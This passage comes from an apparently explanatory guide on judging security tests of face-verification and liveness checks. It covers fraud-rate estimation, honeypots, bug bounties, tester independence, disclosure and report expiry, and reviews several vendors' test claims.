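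| Testers had all model parameters for adversarial examples | Most attackers have only the app | Too high, unless the model leaks | Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not rule out calculated attacks |
| Six phone models in office lighting | Attackers choose the phone and the light | Probably too low | ANSSI and BSI on attackers' control of the setting; no trials on other phones |
| Face check tested alone | Forged documents, staff review and helpline | Unknown | Later checks stopped the applicant in Japan; nobody has tested the bank's helpline |
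| Forgery tools available in October 2026 | Tools released since then | Too low, increasingly so | Chandra and colleagues on newer video generators |

Counting the rows that say "too low" and "too high" doesn't show whether the differences cancel out, because one untested attack that works 40% of the time can outweigh all the others. If the bank has only rough estimates, it can calculate a range. Suppose untested kinds make up between 10% and 30% of 1,000 attacks and succeed between 10% and 40% of the time, while tested kinds succeed 1% of the time. Between 19 and 127 attacks would then succeed, a range wide enough to justify collecting better data.

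### Fraud records and the fraud nobody finds

The bank can start with its own fraud records. For every confirmed case, staff should record the kind of attack, how it reached the system, the phone and app version, and how and when the bank found out. These records are hard to compare with other banks' figures because the categories differ. According to the OECD, an initiative by South Africa's financial conduct authority identified 73 types of fraud, while many authorities in the EU use a classification from the Euro Banking Association. The selfie-fraud taxonomy that Singal describes may help if banks adopt it.

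Records of blocked attacks understate how common the most dangerous kinds are. In the example with 1,000 attacks, the bank blocks 693 attacks of tested kinds and 180 of untested kinds, so untested kinds make up 21% of blocked attacks but 30% of all attacks.

Adding the frauds that investigators discover later doesn't fully correct this. Suppose they find all seven successful attacks of the tested kinds but only 30 of the 120 successful attacks of untested kinds. The bank then knows of 910 attacks, of which 37 succeeded, and calculates a success rate of 4.1% instead of 12.7%. For the untested kinds alone, it calculates 14% instead of 40%. An increase in recorded fraud can also be a good sign, if it happens because investigators have become better at finding fraud.

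A random audit avoids much of this bias because it doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion. Suppose the bank approved 20,000 accounts in the month, including the 127 fraudulent ones. It picks 1,000 at random and asks the customers to confirm their identity at a branch. The audit would find about six fraudulent accounts. If it found six, the 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate would be 0.2% to 1.3%, or roughly 44 to 260 of the 20,000 accounts. The bank should report non-responders separately, since fraudsters are the least likely to turn up.

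Two independent ways of finding fraud can give an estimate of how much both missed. If complaints from victims reveal 40 fraudulent accounts and a review of payments reveals 30, with ten accounts on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120. The two methods together found 60, so they missed an estimated 60. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an account's chance of being on the other. If both methods mainly find clumsy frauds, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

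### Honeypots and bug bounties

A honeypot is a decoy that honest users have no reason to visit, such as a separate copy of the face check without access to real accounts. Nearly everything that arrives there is an attack, so the bank can study new tools without separating attacks from customers' selfies. If the decoy runs the same software as the real service, the bank can also measure how often those attacks succeed. But a honeypot mostly attracts automated or careless attackers, and a skilled fraudster may recognise it and stay away. It is therefore better for discovering new kinds of attack than for estimating how common they are.

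In a bug bounty, the bank pays outsiders who report a working attack. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bounties as a way for companies and researchers to work together. Bounties are especially useful for finding kinds of attack that the laboratory's testers didn't think of, which the bank can add to its next test. Participants normally report only their successes, so the bank can't calculate a success rate unless the rules also require a log of failed attempts.

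An unclaimed reward for finding a working attack is better evidence of security when the reward is large. If a fraudster can take €10,000 of credit from each new account, an unclaimed reward of €500 is very weak evidence that the check is secure, because someone who has found a working attack could earn far more by using or selling it.

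## Publishing the report and judging one

Before publishing its results and the list of ways its tests differ from real fraud, the bank must decide how much to reveal and how long the report stays valid. Readers will also want to know who did the testing, because nearly everyone who tests these products has some interest in the outcome.

### Who runs the tests

The supplier's own staff know the code best and can attack every version before its release. But their employer loses sales if the attacks succeed, and management can keep a test secret. A good in-house result therefore deserves little weight, but a bad one is much more believable because a supplier has no reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

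An outside firm has less to lose from reporting failures, although it would like the client to hire it again. Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing* describes a test by one such firm, SocialProof Security. Injection attacks repeatedly succeeded against the browser version of Incode's identity check, but none worked in the retest after Incode fixed the problems. The test shows that paid testers can find real weaknesses, but the headline covers only the mobile app, so a buyer who reads no further won't learn about the browser failures.

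An accreditation body confirms that a laboratory meets ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for the competence of testing laboratories, for the tests in its published scope. Accreditation gives some assurance about the laboratory's staff, equipment and records, but none about the product or whether the client asked for easy attacks. BixeLab, which holds such an accreditation, calls it just a baseline for choosing a laboratory, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab addresses market confusion around biometrics testing with new resources*.

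The scope of a laboratory's accreditation matters most for injection tests. NVLAP, the US accreditation programme, doesn't cover them, but other countries' accreditation bodies may. iProov describes its injection test by the British laboratory Ingenium as accredited. A trust service that needs an accredited injection test by the end of 2026 should check the laboratory's scope before booking.

Laboratories can also have conflicts of interest. Carta edits both the European specification for injection tests and the planned international standard, and directs CLR Labs, which sells such tests. Biometric Update's *Unissey first to receive Injection Attack Detection certification* reports that the French supplier Unissey received the first certificate under the specification from CLR CERT, the laboratory's own certification department. In a field this small, the people who can write a standard probably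 also work with it. Still, a second opinion from the same company adds less than one from a separate body, which is the arrangement the FIDO Alliance uses.

A public body such as the DHS attacks every product the same way and has no product to sell, so its results are the best for comparing products. But it decides what to test and when, and a bank can't order a test of its own configuration. Suppliers also still write the publicity. After the DHS tests in March, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its system had met "100% of all performance thresholds" for attack detection. A hurried reader could think the system stopped every attack, but it missed 3.3% of them. A week later, the company revised the announcement to "refine language" about these results.

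A bank doesn't need a perfectly neutral tester. It can choose the attacks itself, pay the laboratory directly, and require the supplier to hand over every test report on the product from the past two years, including those on failed rounds.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Suppliers have a serious argument for secrecy. A report that describes a working attack saves the next attacker from having to find it, and customers may run the vulnerable version for months before they update. Even a list of failed attacks helps fraudsters by showing them which ones to skip. If the exact test items become public, suppliers can also train their detectors on them, which would make the next test much less informative.

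The argument against secrecy is that it hurts buyers more than fraudsters. Fraudsters can find out what works by attacking the service, but buyers usually have only the documents. Buyers who can't see which attacks the laboratory tried can't tell a thorough test from a trivial one, so suppliers have little reason to pay for a thorough one.

A buyer needs to know that a laboratory used silicone masks of 15 people, but doesn't need the recipe for the masks. *ISO/IEC 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Testing* (Singh, 2023) shows how many details a laboratory can publish without teaching a competent fraudster much. It is BixeLab's full report on an identity app from the Australian company BRYK, which uses FaceTec's server software. BixeLab marked it "commercial in confidence", but it is now on FaceTec's website. It lists 14 attack species with 150 attacks each, how many people were copied,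 how testers held each item, and the thickness of the photo paper.

The report also contains facts that announcements rarely include. The app didn't respond to 6.67% of the videos that testers played on a laptop. The results came from earlier tests for a FIDO certificate, so a buyer who has both the report and the certificate doesn't have two independent tests.

For the bank's own report, a reasonable division would be:

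| Who can read it | Contents |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Versions and settings, attack species, all counts, rejected honest users, untested attacks, the tester and its client, open vulnerabilities by severity, expiry date |
| Buyers and regulators, under a confidentiality agreement | The laboratory's full report, the points for each successful attack, the forgery tools used, failed rounds and repairs |
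| The supplier and the laboratory | Working attack files, step-by-step methods, hidden triggers, the volunteers' biometric data |

The last row needs a safeguard, because a supplier could also claim secrecy when it has nothing to show. An auditor the buyer trusts can inspect the withheld material and confirm that it matches the counts. Most secrets should also have an end date. Once customers have installed the repair, the supplier can move the description of the attack up a row.

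An unrepaired vulnerability is the hardest case. If the bank reveals that injected deepfakes work on Android, it may attract attackers. If it says nothing, other companies that use the same software will face a risk they don't know about. The bank can publish the vulnerability's existence, severity and planned repair date, and give the attack method only to the supplier. The confidentiality agreement should also let a buyer report a vulnerability to its regulator. Otherwise the supplier can use the agreement to conceal vulnerabilities.

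### When the report expires

In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) interviews Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, who studies certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Her team matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. Excluding smartcards, about six in ten of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date, so a buyer who read only the certificate would not have known about them. The figure doesn't separate flaws the evaluators missed from flaws introduced by later updates. It also covers IT products in general, so it is only a rough guide for face checks.

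Old letters stay online, so they are easy to misuse. Audette (2020) confirmed for iBeta that 750 presentation attacks on Idemia's Web Capture SDK had failed on an iPhone 8. In October 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its WebCapture SDK had passed BixeLab's independent injection test. The name has hardly changed in six years, but the software presumably has, so a buyer who combined the two results would be crediting one product with passing tests that were run on different versions.

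Suppliers sometimes claim a result for more versions than the laboratory tested. FaceTec lists BixeLab's 2,100 attacks of June 2023 as a test of "SDK v9.x". BixeLab's report of the same date covers BRYK's app with server version 9.6.30. The test is not evidence that other 9.x versions are just as good, though they may be.

The bank's report could end with an expiry clause: "These results apply to app version 4.2 with server version 7.1, at a match threshold of 60 and an alarm threshold of 50. They expire on 30 October 2027, or on the day of any event listed below." The table lists these events.

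| Event | Why the old result may be wrong | Smallest sensible test |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Retraining can improve detection of one species and weaken it for another | All species again, starting with the worst |
| Threshold change | Both error rates change | Recalculation from stored scores, then new trials with honest users |
| New phone, browser or camera | The detector receives different images, and attackers get different ways in | Presentation and injection attacks on the new device |
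| New attack tool | The laboratory's forgeries are no longer the best available | Trials with the new tool only |
| Fraud incident | Somebody has found a way in | Reproduction of the attack, then related attacks by the same route |

A change in the surrounding software can also affect the results. In iBeta's letter on Iris ID's iBar 600E device, Borgstrom (2025) reports that the testers used a demonstration application on a Windows 11 PC. A customer who connects the device to a different application should repeat at least a few attacks with that application.

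The bank should also expect new attacks as its checks become harder to fool. The Biometrics Institute (2026) observes that fraudsters then move to more sophisticated methods, especially injection. If the system does very well against masks, the bank therefore has reason to test it against injection again soon.

Suppliers can reasonably object that they can't return to the laboratory after every update. iBeta's test of Identy's face software took two weeks, and some suppliers may update their models every month. The FIDO Alliance's *Battling Deepfakes with Certified Identity Verification* describes a cheaper "delta" certification that the Alliance offers for minor updates. But a change that looks minor in the code can alter every error rate, so the supplier shouldn't be the only one to decide which updates are minor. One solution is to replay stored attack recordings against every release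 and return to the laboratory if more of them get through than before. This works for software that examines finished images, but a check that asks the user to move needs live trials.

### The table of contents

A complete report needs the following parts, in this order. If a part doesn't apply, the report should still list it and give a one-line reason.

1. **Summary:** the exact claim, the worst result, the share of honest users rejected, and the expiry date.
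2. **Tester:** who ran the tests, who paid, who chose the attacks, and what the accreditation covers.
3. **Target of evaluation:** versions, devices, thresholds, retry limits, and the parts left out.
4. **Threat model:** the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.
5. **Coverage:** every attack family with its label, as in the bank's coverage table.
6. **Presentation attacks:** one row per species, as in the table with the silicone masks.
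7. **Injection attacks:** a grid of methods and instruments, with points for each success, as in the table of three imaginary attacks.
8. **Calculated changes to the input:** the budget, the attack settings and the checks for a faulty attack.
9. **Language models:** goals, attempts, safeguards and the judge's error rates.
10. **Training data and model files:** provenance, trigger searches and extraction trials.
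11. **Results:** counts, rates and intervals, as in the model results table.
12. **Differences from the field:** as in the table of known gaps.
13. **Vulnerabilities:** what the testers found, what the supplier repaired, and the residual risk.
14. **Validity:** the events that call for a new test, as in the table above.
15. **Annexes:** configuration logs, definitions, the laboratory's own statement, and how to request the confidential parts.

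Published claims are much shorter than this. Bakhtina suggests that a buyer with an hour look for the exact product and version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration, and anything listed as out of scope. Those items are a good starting point for the examples below.

### Advai's face verification case

The UK government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques includes Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks*. Advai, a British testing company, used manipulated images, fake imagery and attacks on the features that the software extracts from a face. It found that beards, glasses and sex-based features unduly influenced the system and recommended more diverse training data. It also acknowledges that its attacks may not cover every real situation and that the system may need continuous re-evaluation.

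The case study leaves out almost everything else, including which product and version were tested, the date of the test, the number of attacks and the success rate. Advai lists "measurable resistance to sophisticated attacks" among the benefits but gives no measurement. The catalogue exists to illustrate testing techniques, and the case study does that, but it is no use as evidence about a product.

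*Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* appears on a government website as a case study from Advai. The OECD's copy points readers to instructions for uploading their own cases to the UK catalogue, so being listed there doesn't make the assessment an official test.

A former Advai tester, who doesn't name the client, gives a less favourable account of what may be the same project. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Facial Verification Systems*, the client's system was one of the most widely used in the UK. The testers calculated transfer attacks on freely available models, and the strongest made commercial systems mistake one person for another. The figures remain confidential. If both accounts describe the same project, the catalogue entry omits the most important result.

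A buyer who hears that "Advai assessed our system" should ask which version Advai tested, how many image pairs it used and how often impersonation succeeded. The buyer should also ask whether the altered images passed the liveness check as well as the face comparison, because Advai describes evading that check as part of the challenge but reports success only in causing mistaken identity. The supplier should say whether it fixed the weakness and whether Advai then tested the system again.

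### Advance.AI's injection test

BixeLab tested several suppliers' injection defences in 2026. The headline of Idemia's October announcement refers to validation against "Deepfake and Biometric Fraud Attacks", a much wider category than injection that would include masks. BixeLab's wording about another client, Singapore-based Advance.AI, is more careful.

Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* gives the versions as 8.5.7 for iOS and 4.1.5 for Android. The testers used virtual cameras, phone emulators, and jailbroken or rooted phones. They injected morphs, deepfakes, animated 3D faces and videos that transfer one person's movements to another's face. BixeLab concludes that "no successful sensor-level injection bypass was observed" within the scope of the tests. It describes the evaluation as "in close alignment" with CEN/TS 18099.

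The article reports "close alignment" but gives neither a level nor the number of attacks. BixeLab used the same phrase for its test of FaceTec's software, in which it tried only four species of injected material, while the specification requires at least ten for Substantial. "Sensor-level" may also mean that the test covered less. For FaceTec, BixeLab tried to send false data directly to the programming interface and reviewed code, but the article on Advance.AI mentions neither. A buyer should ask which level the test would have satisfied, how many attempts the testers made with each method, and whether they attacked the interface behind the app.

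Liang (2026), in *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*, reports that ShareID's certification covers ISO/IEC 30107-3, ISO/IEC 19989-3 and CEN/TS 18099, the three documents that matter under ETSI's rules. When a supplier has several certificates, a trust service should check that the same version of the product passed every test, and that the service is running that version.

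### iBeta's letter on Identy

Borgstrom (2025), iBeta's director of biometrics, signed a two-page letter on version 6.3.0 of Identy's face software. iBeta tested the software on a Samsung Galaxy S20 and an iPhone 15 between 23 September and 6 October 2025. It used five attack species, with 150 attacks per species on each phone and a limit of 24 hours for each. All 1,500 attacks failed. The letter includes the messages that counted as failures, such as a request to move slightly to change the lighting.

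The letter doesn't name the five species, give a version for the server software that both phones used, or state an expiry date. The rejection rate for honest users is in the final report, which the letter doesn't include.

The company's publicity fills some of these gaps. *Identy.io Achieves ISO/IEC 30107-3 Level 2 PAD Compliance with Perfect Score* (2025) lists silicone masks, 3D-printed faces, latex masks and "AI deepfakes". The letter doesn't mention deepfakes. The testers may well have shown deepfakes on a screen, which would be a legitimate presentation attack, but a reader could easily conclude that the product also withstands injected deepfakes.

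SecurityInfoWatch's *Identy.io Earns Perfect Score in NIST-Certified Biometric Anti-Spoofing Test* also reports that the system rejected one of 550 genuine presentations, or 0.18%. That is an excellent rate, though the letter's plan of 50 presentations per species and phone would give a total of only 500. The headline is wrong to call the test NIST-certified, because NIST's programme accredited the laboratory and certified nothing about Identy's software. In a notice at the front of its report for BRYK, BixeLab forbids its clients to make such claims.

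A buyer should ask Identy for the final report, the server version, and a breakdown of the attacks by species. It should also ask what the other 50 honest presentations were.

### Signs of a weak report

Some weaknesses are visible without any technical knowledge:

- **Honest uses among the attacks.** Aware announced that no injection attack had succeeded across "900 BixeLab test scenarios", according to ID Tech Wire (2026). Only 600 of these were attacks. Rallies' *Aware’s Intelligent Liveness Blocks 600 Injection Attacks, Achieves 0% Error Rate* shows that the other 300 were honest uses.
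- **A level from nowhere.** FaceTec published BixeLab's injection letter under the title "Level 5 Pass Letter". The letter assigns no level, and CEN/TS 18099 has only three. A laboratory's own scale is acceptable if buyers can read its definition. Ingenium's Level 4, for example, adds longer testing and more complex attacks to the European specification.
- **"First" and "only".** In June 2026, Advance.AI called itself one of only four suppliers worldwide to complete BixeLab's injection evaluation, in *The Next Frontier of Identity Fraud* (2026). By September, Burt (2026), in *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*, counted eight suppliers that had passed an independent injection test at some laboratory. Such numbers show how few suppliers have passed so far, and say little about which product is safer.
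- **A verdict on the method.** BixeLab concluded that Verichains' TrueID software "was tested in compliance with the applicable ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifications". This describes how the laboratory worked and leaves open how the product did. The test had 100 attack transactions across four species. With 25 for each, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 11% even if every attack had failed.
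- **A perfect score without a history.** A report that doesn't mention earlier rounds may leave out failures like those in Incode's browser test, which show which attacks to repeat after the next update.
- **No untested attacks.** No laboratory can try everything in a few weeks. If a report lists nothing as untested, its authors either didn't look for the gaps or decided not to print them.
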